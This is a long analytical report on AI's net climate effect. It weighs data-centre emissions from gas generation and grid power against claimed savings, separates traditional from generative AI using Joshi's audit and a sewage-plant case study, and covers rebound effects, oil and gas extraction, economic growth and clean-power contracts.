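The 60% figure is too high for average use and the 0.45 figure is too low for the emission rate, but the two errors roughly cancel. Either way, on-site gas could emit more in 2030 than the 403 Harvard sites did. Neither range includes methane that leaks from wells and pipelines. The IEA's projections for all data centres may already include some of these emissions, so the two shouldn't be added together.

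The figure of 505 grams per unit of electricity is about 45% higher than the US grid average, so a company that chooses on-site gas over a grid connection will usually raise its emissions.

It is uncertain how much of this developers will build. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the US pipeline of on-site gas projects for data centres at 47 GW, and satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the projects. Techstrong's *Big Tech Was Green Until AI Needed a Few More Gigawatts* (2026) counts about 90 GW of announced on-site generation for US data centres, of which about 2 GW is operating. One reason for doubt is that on-site power from less reliable turbines costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. Most developers would rather have a grid connection,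 and many plan to keep the generators as backup once they get one.

### The planned supply

*State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (Joshi, 2026) reports that a selection of major US data-centre projects is buying 70% fossil power, 15% grid power that is partly fossil, and 15% renewable power. Amazon, long a leading buyer of renewables, is seeking 64% fossil power for its new projects. Fossil plants' share of the generating capacity waiting to connect to the US grid rose from 26% in August 2024 to 51% in August 2026.

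The first figure describes the projects Joshi selected and shouldn't be read as an industry average. A sample of large, recent projects will include a lot of on-site gas generation, because such sites can't wait for a grid connection.

The queue figure is broader, and data from Texas provide a rough check on it. In January 2026 the state's queue held 225 GW of wind and solar projects and 57 GW of gas, twice as much gas as nine months earlier. If the gas plants ran at 60% of capacity and the wind and solar farms at 30%, gas would supply about a third of the electricity. That is well below 51%, but Texas has more wind and sun than most states, and the direction of change is the same. The queue includes plants for every kind of customer, and developers will abandon many of them.

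Joshi's estimate of emissions from Anthropic's gas generators also looks too high. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed in November 2026 to buy 1.7 GW of generators, which Joshi says would emit about 6 Mt of CO2e a year. At 0.505 tonnes per megawatt-hour, all the generators would have to run at 80% of capacity around the clock to emit that much, leaving few or no spares. They would emit 3 to 4 Mt a year if Anthropic used them as a site's main supply, with the spare capacity the IEA considers necessary, and much less if they were used as backup.

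Joshi also writes that AI may already emit more across its life cycle than all international aviation. International flights emit over 500 Mt of CO2 a year, more than six times the top of De Vries-Gao's range for running AI. For Joshi's claim to hold, making the chips and buildings would have to emit several times as much as the electricity does, and none of the other estimates here supports that.

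### What companies report

Google's 2026 environmental report shows how the counting method can determine whether emissions appear to rise or fall. In 2025 Google used 37% more electricity than the year before, but its operational emissions fell by 2% after subtracting the clean power it had bought. Its supply-chain emissions, which include those from making servers and constructing buildings, rose. Location-based emissions from electricity would have stayed flat only if the grids Google uses had become 27% cleaner in one year. Location-based counting adds about 12 Mt to Alphabet's total for 2025.

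The market-based figure reflects real contracts, and some of the wind and solar farms they cover would not exist without them. Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, and data-centre companies' agreements equal almost half of the sector's electricity use. Some of the contracts are for newer technologies, such as small nuclear reactors. In Europe, by Joshi's figures, renewable contracts covered only a fifth of data centres' electricity use in 2025.

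Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* added up the latest annual figures from six of the largest operators and got 171 million tons, 30 million more than the year before. Emissions fell on some measures at a few companies, but on every plausible measure at none. The total is nearly as large as the IEA's figure for all the world's data centres, which suggests that it includes many other sources. Amazon's emissions, for example, include those of its delivery vans and warehouses. The total is evidence that the companies' emissions are growing, but it is a poor measure of what their data centres emit.

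Company reports also miss a lot of computing. Hyperscale operators control about 44% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Computing's *Built at any cost*. Many AI developers rent their computers, so their emissions may appear in the owner's report, combined with those of other customers. Joshi writes that Anthropic has never disclosed energy or emissions data. The company has said that much of the new generation for its data centres will be natural gas, that it is considering renewables, and that it will invest in removing carbon from the air. Without figures for its electricity use, outsiders can't tell how much carbon it would need to remove.

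### The argument that the share is small

Defenders of AI often point out that data centres cause only a small share of global emissions. Data centres use just over 1% of the world's electricity and cause 0.5% of the CO2 from burning fuel. By 2030 their share of those emissions rises to 1% in the IEA's central case and 1.4% in its faster one, which Carbon Brief describes as a relatively small contribution to climate change in the short term. Data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in global electricity demand to 2030. Two IEA staff members wrote in RiEnergia that fears of AI supercharging climate change "appear overstated", and said the same of hopes that AI alone will solve the problem.

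Data centres do not appear to be a leading cause of climate change. One person's use also adds little, since a simple text query now takes less than half a watt-hour.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025, despite the efficiency gains that some defenders say will solve the rest of the problem. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months. If each task took a tenth of the energy, people must have run about 15 times as many tasks or switched to ones that use more energy. They probably did both, and an agent's task can take tens of watt-hours. The IEA expects total consumption to keep rising in the near term, partly because cheaper AI attracts more use.

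The main objection to the small-share argument is that data centres' emissions are growing. Global emissions have to fall quickly to meet climate targets, but data centres are among the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions the IEA expects to rise until 2030. In the Lift-Off Case, their emissions grow more than any other sector's. An increase from 180 Mt to 350 or 500 Mt would offset cuts made in other sectors. Still, that increase of 170 to 320 Mt over a decade is less than 1% of the 35 Gt emitted by burning fuel, and decisions about coal plants, cars and heating will affect total emissions far more.

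Demand is also more concentrated than the global share suggests. Data centres are on course to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, and more than half in Japan. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites in the Harvard study, which use about 21 TWh a year, and together with Oregon, Ohio and Iowa it accounts for over half of the study's electricity use. Fan (2026) notes that data centre demand is far more geographically concentrated than demand from electric cars. A utility can supply a million new electric cars across a country with small upgrades in many places, but a single large campus may need its own power plant. Location also affects emissions, since a kilowatt-hour in Wyoming produces more than twice the emissions of one in Oregon.

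Large customers in Texas had requested grid connections totalling 63 GW by December 2024, over 230 GW by January 2026 and 474 GW by August 2026. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the August 2026 total. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. These projects can't all be real, and the IEA warns that queues are a poor guide to future demand. But a power plant takes years to build and can run for decades, so Texas utilities have to decide how much gas capacity to order before they know which data centres will open.

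## Whether the AI that cuts emissions is the AI that needs new data centres

The best-measured savings, from contrail forecasts, chiller controls and methane detection, came from traditional AI. Some of these uses predate the current construction boom. Google was using machine learning to cool its servers in 2016. But most of AI's new demand for electricity comes from generative AI. If one kind of system produces the savings and another produces the emissions, the savings can't justify the emissions, however large the savings are.

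This *separability objection* challenges step 5 of the argument, that the cuts depend on the new data centres. Suppose, using invented numbers, that traditional AI saves 300 Mt a year and emits 5 Mt, while generative AI saves nothing and emits 200 Mt. AI as a whole then has a net benefit of 95 Mt, so the net-benefit claim is true, but the benefit would be 295 Mt without generative AI.

### Bicycles and rockets

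David Rolnick, a computer scientist at McGill University, co-founded Climate Change AI, a non-profit that promotes using machine learning on climate problems. In a social media post quoted by Joshi, he distinguished the systems that do useful climate work from those that use a lot of power, such as ChatGPT, and wrote that "we can have the former without the latter".

The journalist Karen Hao, author of *Empire of AI*, compares the term "AI" to "transportation", which covers both bicycles and rockets, and the benefits of bicycles don't justify building rockets. In an interview with Drilled, a climate news outlet, Hao said that the AI systems useful for climate and health are built for one task, are often very small, and take little energy to develop. She also said that the techniques Climate Change AI lists have "absolutely nothing to do with" large generative systems.

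The absence of chatbots from the list proves little, because the list comes from a survey that Rolnick and others first published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Rolnick's own position is also less absolute than Hao's. In the slides for a talk, *AI and Climate Change: Opportunities, challenges, and dangers*, Rolnick recommends "some big generative AI" and "lots of small, focused AI". Rolnick thinks the mistake is to use language models for everything, and that switching to smaller language models doesn't fix it.

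### How much computing a climate application needs

Sewage treatment is a good test case because there are estimates of both the saving from AI and the electricity the AI uses. Blowing air through the water, so that microbes can break down pollutants, takes about half of a typical plant's electricity. Operators tend to supply too much air, to be sure of meeting legal limits. The French start-up PureControl makes software that reads sensors, weather forecasts and power prices, usually every 15 minutes, and controls when and how hard the blowers run. The utility company Veolia uses it at nearly 200 of its plants.

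*AI and Climate Change* (Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from about 15 of these plants. The plants used nearly 10% less electricity on days when the software was in control all day than on days when it was off. The software itself used less than 1% as much electricity as it saved. In the rare cases where a plant needed new hardware, the AI's lifetime emissions cancelled at most 30% to 45% of the emissions saved.

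The 10% figure may change. Days with the software off could differ in other ways, for instance if a storm or a broken sensor made the operators switch it off. To address this, the researchers plan to study unplanned interruptions and compare plants that have the software with plants still waiting for it. Veolia and PureControl were also partners in the study, and Veolia published it jointly with Microsoft.

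One plant in the study used 1,108 kWh on a September day. At a plant of about that size, a 10% saving is 110 kWh a day, so the software would use at most 1.1 kWh a day. Across 200 such plants, the software would use at most about 80,000 kWh a year. The table compares this with training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as estimated in a commentary from Cambridge's Bennett School (2025), and with running a large data centre at the average load the IEA assumes.

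| Use of electricity | kWh |
|---|---|
| PureControl's software at 200 plants, for a year | Up to 80,000 |
| Training GPT-3, once | 1,287,000 |
| A 1 GW data centre at 70% of its maximum, for a year | 6.1 billion |

The large data centre would use as much electricity in about seven minutes as the sewage software uses in a year. In under two hours, it would use as much as training GPT-3 did. That comparison reflects the age of the GPT-3 figure, but developers seldom publish figures for newer models. The sewage software figure in the top row is also rough, since many plants are larger and the estimate may leave out the electricity used to develop the software. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would be only about 0.1% of the large site's annual use.

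Google's figures support the same conclusion. The computing for its Solar API emitted about 1,000 tonnes in 2024, according to Google's environmental report, as quoted by Joshi. That is less than 0.01% of the 11.5 million tonnes that Google reported as its own emissions that year. Google expects the panels installed with the tool's help in 2024 to save about 6 million tonnes over their lifetime. Even if the tool caused only 1% of that, the saving would be about 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times what its computing emitted.

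Rolnick describes Galileo, a model for analysing satellite data, which has about 1 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Systems such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek have about 1 trillion, and Rolnick considers them no help with this kind of work.

### The Schneider Electric scenarios

These examples don't show how much electricity each type of AI uses worldwide. For that, Joshi used *Artificial Intelligence and electricity*, in which Paccou and Wijnhoven (2024) modelled AI's electricity use from 2025 to 2035. They did the work for Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment to data centres. They used system dynamics, which represents feedback between parts of a system. For example, cheaper computing can raise demand until a shortage of grid connections slows construction.

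Techzine's *Schneider Electric warns of AI's impact on energy use* lists the four scenarios as Sustainable AI, Limits to Growth, Abundance Without Boundaries and Energy Crisis. AI's electricity use rises between 2025 and 2030 in all of them. In Joshi's chart of the results, generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much energy as traditional AI in 2030, depending on the scenario.

If those two types make up all of AI, traditional AI's share is between 7% and 14%. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, of which traditional AI would use 31 to 66 TWh. Judging by the IEA's growth figures, these data centres used roughly 155 TWh in 2025, so traditional AI in 2030 could run on less than half of the AI capacity that existed in 2025. Only part of that use would be for climate work, since traditional AI is also used to recommend films and choose advertisements.

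This calculation combines projections for 2030 from two models that may define AI differently. Schneider Electric's *The triangle that explains AI's energy problem* (2025) describes the company's later scenarios for the United States as possible trajectories, "not predictions". The 6-to-14 range is therefore best read as support for the general point that generative AI will probably use several times more electricity than traditional AI.

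### Joshi's audit of 154 claims

The objection also holds only if most of the savings come from traditional AI. Joshi's *The AI Climate Hoax* tested this by sorting published claims. Six campaign groups, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth U.S., commissioned the report, and a seventh, AlgorithmWatch, also hosts it on its website.

Joshi looked for institutions' public statements that an AI technology will lead to a material net decrease in emissions. He chose eight sources for their prominence: two chapters of the IEA's *Energy and AI*, the paper by Stern and colleagues, Google's 2025 environmental report, and four texts from Microsoft or its staff. In September and October 2025, he identified 154 separate claims of a climate benefit in these sources and coded each in two ways.

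The first code was the type of AI. Traditional AI included:

- software that makes predictions, such as wind forecasts
- computer vision, which interprets images
- "physical" AI, such as robots and self-driving cars
- "narrow" generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on reports by the UN's climate science panel
- 17 claims too vague to assign to one of these types, though none involved a consumer chatbot

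The other category was consumer generative AI, general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. By this count, 150 claims (97%) concerned traditional AI and 4 (3%) concerned consumer generative AI. All four came from a 2023 Microsoft playbook. One was that GitHub Copilot helps programmers write code up to 55% faster, which is not an emissions saving. Joshi found no case in which consumer generative AI had led to a material, verifiable and substantial cut in emissions.

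The second code was the best evidence cited for each claim:

| Best evidence cited | Share of the 154 claims |
|---|---|
| Published academic research | 26% |
| Corporate websites and reports | 29% |
| News media, NGOs, institutions or unpublished papers | 8% |
| None | 36% |

Some of the IEA report's citations were very weak, though it also cites many academic papers. The IEA wrote that AI tools can cut wasted building materials by up to 50%, and cited the website of a company that sells construction cost estimates. It cited a maritime website with no named authors for a 5% fuel saving at the cruise operator Carnival.

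### What the audit can and can't support

The 74% of industry claims that Friends of the Earth's press release, *Report Exposes Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax* (2026), calls "unproven" are those that did not cite published academic research. They could include a real saving that a company metered and reported on its website. A claim in the other 26% could rest on a published simulation that nobody has tried in a real building. The figure measures how well the sources documented their claims, and it is a bad result even on that measure. Joshi himself writes that the results don't suggest AI will have no climate benefits, and that some of the examples include measured reductions.

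The 97% figure has other limits. The eight sources are a selection, and half of them come from one company. They don't include OpenAI, although Altman's promise to fix the climate is about the most capable AI rather than wind forecasts. Counting claims gives a minor improvement in one factory the same weight as a gigatonne saving. Joshi also left out the mathematical models behind the largest estimates.

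Leaving out the 17 vague claims would keep the figure at 97% (133 of 137). It matters more that the audit's "traditional" category includes some systems that need a lot of computing. Joshi's scheme counts narrow generative AI as traditional, such as a chatbot that answers questions only about climate reports. That chatbot may be a large commercial language model with a restricted set of documents, running on the same chips as ChatGPT. The category also includes self-driving vehicles, whose software takes far more computing to develop than a pump controller's.

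The sponsors campaign against fossil fuels or the practices of technology companies, which is a reason to check the coding. Anyone can do so, because Joshi has published the full spreadsheet. The main result is unlikely to change much, because it is consistent with the trials and deployments that researchers have measured independently, none of which used a chatbot.

### Where the two kinds of AI overlap

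Defenders of the build-out can reply that traditional and generative AI share underlying technology. Galileo is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and like them it first learns from unlabelled data. The two kinds of AI can also run on the same chips and use the same programming tools, and the AI boom has funded improvements to both.

This is a fair account of how the technology developed, but a weak argument for more construction. Once researchers have published a method, others can use it without another data centre. More construction would help the climate in this way only if it led to new methods that climate researchers need and would not otherwise get. Meanwhile, developers of generative AI compete with everybody else for scarce memory chips and grid connections.

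*Foundation models*, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, also make it harder to separate the AI that cuts emissions from the AI that needs new data centres. Researchers build them for weather and for new materials, and *AI for Energy, Water, and Waste Management*, a joint report by the Veolia Institute and Microsoft, counts materials discovery among AI's contributions to sustainability. But a foundation model need not be large. Galileo, for example, handles several satellite tasks by adding a small classifier for each.

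Weather and materials models can be much bigger than Galileo, but they have few users. A weather service runs its forecast a few times a day, while hundreds of millions of people send requests to chatbots. This difference matters because use accounts for about 90% of a language model's lifetime energy, according to *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025).

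Language-model agents are a more serious problem for the objection. An agent can write the software for a small controller, which then saves energy for years without using the large model again. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 tasks at 50 watt-hours each to build and test a controller for one sewage plant. That is 500 kWh, which the plant in the example above would save in five days. If engineers would have written the same controller a year later, the agent accounts for only one year of savings, which is still about 80 times the electricity it used.

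So generative AI could cut emissions even if every controller that directly reduces them is traditional. Joshi's audit would probably miss such savings, because a company would report the controller and not the tool that wrote it. The savings are also hard to see in economic data. Koomey (2026), in *A short framing article about energy use and AI, just released*, notes that current large-scale models don't represent the effects of technology changes in enough detail, and that testing how those effects interact may require new models.

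However, the agent example justifies only the computing used for such work. If 1% of requests to large models help engineers cut emissions, those requests can be well worth their electricity without justifying data centres built for the other 99%. No developer in the sources here has published what share of its requests help cut emissions.

### Evidence from 2026, and Microsoft's argument

Veolia now uses both kinds of AI, which allows a comparison within one company. Mistral AI's *Veolia is enhancing operational efficiency and transparency with AI* (April 2026) describes an assistant, built on the French developer's language models, that lets Veolia's 218,000 employees ask questions about running water, waste and energy plants. It reports significant improvements in access to knowledge and in efficiency. Those improvements may well reduce emissions, but the evidence is a vendor's statement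 about efficiency, whereas the evidence for PureControl's software consists of electricity readings with and without it.

AI might also cut emissions from office work. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment* compares people processing supply-chain documents by themselves with people assisted by a language-model agent. Such a comparison can easily overstate the agent's savings by counting the office lighting and heating for the time saved. If an agent takes a minute over a document that would take a clerk an hour, the clerk usually stays in the office and does something else, so the building emits as much as before and the agent's electricity is extra.

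Amy Luers, who leads sustainability science at Microsoft, has made the broadest case on the other side. According to Joshi, Luers argued in *Net zero needs AI*, a 2025 comment in *Nature*, that AI will bring a net climate benefit and greatly accelerate progress towards global climate goals. She cited the IEA and Stern and colleagues, and included a chart showing a net reduction in emissions.

The savings in the IEA's estimate come from applications that mostly use traditional AI. Rolnick and Hao object to comparing those savings with the emissions of all data centres. The argument about acceleration is harder to dismiss, since a general-purpose tool could speed up many kinds of climate work at once. But that argument supports new data centres only if the acceleration comes from the large models that fill them. Luers also co-wrote a more cautious paper in the same year, *The Earth alignment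 principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025), which calls AI's environmental impact "uncertain" and describes both large opportunities and large risks.

In Microsoft's joint report with Veolia, Abitbol and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of AI. They complain that people extrapolate from the power needed to train the largest language models to every use of AI. They say this in defence of AI, since a sewage controller shouldn't be judged by a chatbot's energy use. By the same reasoning, the controller's savings shouldn't be counted as a benefit of chatbots.

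### How far the two can be separated today

The AI applications with measured savings are almost entirely separate from the AI that needs new data centres. They use very little computing, several predate the AI boom, and a company could keep all of them running without building more capacity for generative AI. Self-driving vehicles are a partial exception among the uses in the IEA's estimate, because developing them takes a lot of computing.

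The separation between the two kinds of AI is less clear for the next generation of tools, since language models already write much of the software that engineers use. If these models make it much cheaper to fit controllers to old factories and sewage plants, they could ease the shortage of digital skills that slows adoption. That would be a climate benefit of generative AI, possibly a large one. Any assessment would still have to weigh it against the data-centre capacity this work needs, and companies could help by publishing how much of their computing goes to it.

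## Effects that the usual comparison leaves out

Even if engineers could measure every saving and every data centre's emissions perfectly, subtracting one from the other would not give AI's full effect on the climate. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation* (2022), Lynn Kaack and colleagues sort the effects into three groups:

- *Computing*: emissions from the electricity that AI uses and from making its hardware.
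- *Immediate effects of applications*: what happens when someone uses AI for a task, such as running a cooling plant or looking for oil.
- *System-level effects*: wider changes that follow, such as people driving more because driving has become cheaper or easier.

The later groups of effects are harder to measure than the first and may well be larger. Headline comparisons usually set the first group, emissions from computing, against the second, the effects of AI's applications, but count only the applications that cut emissions. Kaack and colleagues' second group also includes applications that raise emissions, such as software that makes very large cattle herds easier to manage.

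Stern and colleagues, for example, left out rebound effects and AI's effects on emission-intensive activities because they wanted to estimate the potential saving. That is a reasonable aim, but they also conclude that the savings would more than offset the emissions from all of AI's activities, and they can't know that without counting those effects.

### Rebound

The arithmetic of a rebound effect is simple:

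*net saving = efficiency gain × (1 − rebound)*

Suppose route-planning software cuts a haulier's fuel use per kilometre by 10%. Deliveries get cheaper, customers order more of them, and the lorries drive 3.3% further. Total fuel use is then 0.90 × 1.033 = 0.93 of what it was, a saving of 7% instead of 10%, so the rebound is 30%. If the lorries drove 11% further, the saving would disappear.

A 30% rebound would reduce the IEA's potential saving of 1,400 Mt to 980 Mt. Rebound alone would have to reach 75% to reduce the saving to roughly 350 Mt, the amount the agency expects data centres to emit in 2035. So a moderate rebound would not overturn the IEA's comparison, provided that the savings happened.

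Self-driving cars, the IEA's example of rebound, could do more damage than extra deliveries because they draw passengers from public transport, which is cleaner. Suppose that self-driving software cuts the emissions of 1,000 car journeys by 10%, from 2 kg each to 1.8 kg, saving 200 kg in total. If the buses keep running with fewer passengers, each passenger who switches from a bus to a car adds 1.8 kg. About 111 switches, or one for every nine existing car journeys, would cancel the saving. Shared or electric cars would do less harm.

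Rebound also applies to AI's own electricity use. In modelling described by MIT's Sloan School of Management, cutting AI's energy intensity to a quarter barely reduced warming without new climate policy, partly because cheaper AI attracted more use. AI's direct emissions also account for only about 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the model, so there is little to prevent.

None of these figures is a measured rebound for AI as a whole. The 30% is illustrative, and the true figure will vary by use. A more efficient cement kiln makes no more cement than builders order, but people may drive more if they can sleep in the car on the way to work.

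### Finding and extracting more oil and gas

Oil companies use AI to interpret seismic surveys, guide drills and predict equipment failures. Processing a three-dimensional seismic survey used to take a year and can now take about two weeks, according to a BCG estimate in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. McKinsey estimates that AI could be worth about $65 billion a year to oil and gas producers in the near term with today's technology, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *AI could unlock $230 billion in annual upstream oil and gas value*. The estimate rises to $230 billion a year if operations became autonomous and companies used AI everywhere they could.

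The most dramatic figure, a trillion more barrels of oil, is a poor estimate of what AI would add. Axios' *AI could unleash a trillion more barrels of oil* (2025) attributed it to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and Beer (2025), in *A trillion more barrels of oil*, converted it to about 400 Gt of emissions, more than 11 years' worth at the current rate of fuel burning. But in Wood Mackenzie's *Every last drop*, analysts used AI to estimate how much more oil existing fields could yield, and arrived at 470 billion to over 1,000 billion barrels. To extract it, companies "merely need to deploy established best practices" and invest. The consultancy also cautions that the oil may not be worth extracting.

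Much of the extra oil would replace oil that companies would otherwise have found elsewhere. Wood Mackenzie expects the world to use just under a trillion barrels by 2050, and expects today's fields to fall almost 300 billion barrels short of that under current plans. Emissions would therefore rise only to the extent that cheaper or more plentiful oil makes people burn more of it.

IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* reports a narrower estimate from Goldman Sachs that, in the United States, AI could cut the cost of drilling new wells by roughly 30% and add 10 to 30 billion barrels to recoverable reserves. At Beer's conversion rate, burning all those barrels would emit 4 to 12 Gt over several decades. Company results so far are more modest. Devon Energy has cut its drilling costs by 12%, according to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG), but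 it credits better well designs and a faster fracturing method as well as AI.

### An estimate of the extra emissions

In August 2026 the journal *npj Climate Action* published a study that tried to work out the effect on the whole energy market. Will and Holly Alpine, who used to work at Microsoft and now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign, led it. Common Dreams names their co-authors as Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University and Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher. They proceeded as follows:

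1. They collected data and forecasts on how AI affects fossil fuel and renewable energy companies.
2. They converted these into "productivity shocks", meaning how much AI improves or speeds up each industry.
3. They fed the shocks into a model of the global economy, with AI adoption ranging from none to heavy, and aligned the results with the IEA's projections for 2035.
4. They compared emissions across 64 scenarios.

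AI's net effect was an extra 0.47 to 1.8 Gt of CO2 a year, after subtracting the emissions it saves by helping renewables. Emissions fell only in scenarios where AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity, Holly Alpine told Axios in *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026). To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improves oil and gas. One likely reason is that fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so the same percentage gain applies to a much larger industry.

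This is an estimate of a potential effect, and it has the same weakness as PwC's because the researchers had to assume the productivity gains. Inside Climate News describes the result as something that already happens "each year", but nobody has measured such an effect. The model also leaves out any clean-technology breakthroughs that AI might bring about.

The comparison with data centres needs adjusting too. News reports put the extra emissions at three to 13 times those of data centres. Using the IEA's figure of 180 Mt for 2024, the range is 2.6 to 10 times. If the results describe 2035, as their alignment with IEA projections suggests, it is fairer to compare them with the roughly 350 Mt expected from data centres that year, which lowers the range to 1.3 to 5 times. Even at the low end, including the extra emissions would more than double the total attributed to AI.

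The oil industry replies that technology also makes production cleaner. A spokesperson for the American Petroleum Institute told Axios that US companies are producing more energy while reducing emissions. AI helps find methane leaks, and S&P Global's *Oil companies race for AI edge in upstream projects* reports that companies use it to reduce flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at wells. Oil Review Middle East reports the IEA's view that AI can help supply oil and gas at lower cost and with lower emissions.

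Lower costs encourage more consumption, which can offset the benefit of cleaner production. Suppose producing a barrel of oil emits 80 kg (an invented figure) and burning it emits 400 kg. If AI cuts production emissions by a quarter, each barrel's total falls from 480 to 460 kg. A 4.3% rise in consumption would then cancel the gain. It is uncertain whether consumption would rise that much, but the industry hopes to sell more. Mike Sommers, head of the American Petroleum Institute, told Axios in 2025 that "the sky is the limit in terms of the production."

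However, these emissions don't count against new data centres any more than the savings from traditional AI count in their favour. Oil companies were heavy users of computing long before chatbots. They owned 11 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in 2000 and 24 in 2024, according to the IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation*. Much of their seismic analysis would continue even if nobody built another data centre for generative AI. Critics who apply the separability objection to the savings from wind forecasts and sewage controllers must also apply it to these emissions.

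### Faster economic growth

If AI makes workers more productive, incomes rise and people buy more things that take energy to make and run. Unlike the effect of using AI in oil exploration, this one depends largely on generative AI, since much of the evidence for it comes from trials in which language models helped people write, program and answer customers.

The IEA estimated how much economic growth from AI would raise energy demand. It took projections from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI raises global economic output in 2035 by 1.3% to 3.8% compared with current trends, and ran the extra output through its energy models for each major economy. In those models, global energy demand rose by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules, which is about the annual energy use of the United Kingdom at the low end and Japan at the high end. The report's summary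 gives a looser range of 1% to 4%.

Energy demand rises by about 0.7% for each 1% of extra output, because most of the growth is in services and in rich countries. Energy use per person in advanced economies has fallen by 15% since the mid-2000s, while output per person has grown by a quarter.

The IEA does not convert the extra energy to emissions. If that energy were as polluting as today's average, it would add roughly 0.3 to 0.9 Gt a year, or 0.9% to 2.6% of the 35 Gt from burning fuel. That estimate is probably too high, since energy should be cleaner by 2035 and richer households may replace old boilers and cars sooner. Even so, the upper end is large enough to cancel most of the IEA's 1.4 Gt of potential savings.

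Forecasts of growth itself vary far more than this range suggests. Among those the IEA cites, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 1.6% to output over ten years, and Goldman Sachs expects 7%. Korinek and Suh explored a scenario in which AI matches human abilities in general and output grows by 18% a year. The economy would then double about every four years, and past links between income and energy use would be a poor guide to future energy use.

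The net-benefit claim is about emissions, so it has to include the emissions that come with growth, even though higher incomes are a benefit in themselves. The IEA adds that energy policy and technology will affect demand much more than AI-driven growth will.

### Competition for grid connections and equipment

Cutting emissions from cars, heating and factories mostly means running them on electricity, which requires some of the same grid capacity that data centres use. Suppose a data centre takes a 100-megawatt connection that could have served 20,000 heat pumps, each of which would have cut emissions by 2 tonnes a year. If the households have to wait two years for the grid to expand, the delay adds 80,000 tonnes of emissions. The data centre's own emissions figure leaves out this increase, which would occur even if the data centre ran entirely on wind power.

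The IEA finds that new data centres can raise electricity prices where supply is tight, which makes heat pumps and electric cars less attractive. But where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs.

Clean electricity can also go to new demand instead of replacing fossil fuels. Researchers at the University of Sussex and Central European University name data centres as one of several causes of this (Welstead 2026, *Energy-hungry AI and air conditioning risk wiping out climate gains*). A calculation of data centres' marginal emissions already includes this effect, so it shouldn't be counted again here.

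It is less clear whether data centres' demand for equipment raises or lowers emissions. Data centres contribute to the long wait for gas turbines, and a utility that can't get a turbine may keep an old coal plant open or build solar panels and batteries instead. Data centres also buy batteries, but the IEA expects them to have only 10 to 12 GW of storage in the United States by 2030, compared with more than 90 GW on the grid. They could also use their batteries to support the grid when demand is high.

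AI may relieve some of the congestion. The IEA estimates that AI could free up to 175 GW of capacity on existing power lines, for example by letting operators run them closer to their true limits. That is more than the 112 GW of growth the agency expects in data-centre capacity between 2025 and 2030. But the 175 GW is another estimate of what AI could do, and spare capacity in one region doesn't help a town in another. Nobody has published a total for how much electrification data centres delay or how much capacity AI has freed.

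### Technology companies as buyers of clean power

The best argument that the usual comparison is too harsh on AI is that AI companies sign contracts for new clean energy. In 2025, Google signed agreements for over 12 GW of what it calls "net-new" clean energy, more than in the previous two years combined. That total includes energy storage, which generates no electricity, and some of the projects may never be built.

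A contract cuts emissions only if it leads to clean power that would not otherwise have existed, a condition known as *additionality*. Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which its owner aims to restart in 2027. That would add 835 megawatts of clean power to the grid. Amazon, by contrast, agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Susquehanna, a nuclear plant that was already running. At 90% of capacity, that is about 15 TWh a year that other customers can no longer use. If gas plants replaced all of it, they would emit about 6 Mt of CO2 a year. The deal would be better for the climate if Susquehanna would otherwise have closed.

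Wind and solar contracts are harder to judge. A long-term buyer helps a developer borrow money, so some projects would fail without one, but others would have found another buyer. Certificates bought separately from the electricity usually do less, because the plant may have been running for years. Microsoft has paused its use of these certificates and is concentrating on adding new power, according to S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026). The pause raised the company's reported emissions, although the change is probably good for the climate.

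Even renewable power contracts that add new plants mostly limit the harm from the companies' own growth. In 2025, data-centre operators signed agreements to buy more than 40 TWh of renewable power a year, while data centres' consumption rose by around 70 TWh, according to the IEA. All their renewable agreements together total about 240 TWh a year, almost half of the sector's consumption. The emissions these agreements avoid could range from zero, if none added a new plant, to about 100 Mt a year, if all of them did, all the plants were running and they displaced power at the 2024 average of 430 grams per kilowatt-hour.

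To cut emissions elsewhere, the companies would have to make clean power cheaper for everyone. They can do little of that for solar panels, which already generate around 2,000 TWh a year and have plenty of other buyers. Early technologies are different, because a manufacturer needs its first few orders before it can learn to build more cheaply. Examples include:

- *Small modular reactors*, which factories would build in standard parts. Plans to supply data centres with them grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW about a year later. The first should start up around 2030.
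- *Next-generation geothermal plants*, which would extract heat from rock in places without natural hot springs. Meta has agreed to buy up to 150 megawatts from the developer Sage Geosystems.
- *Long-duration storage*. One data-centre operator signed up for a battery project that would hold four times as much energy as the previous record-holder.

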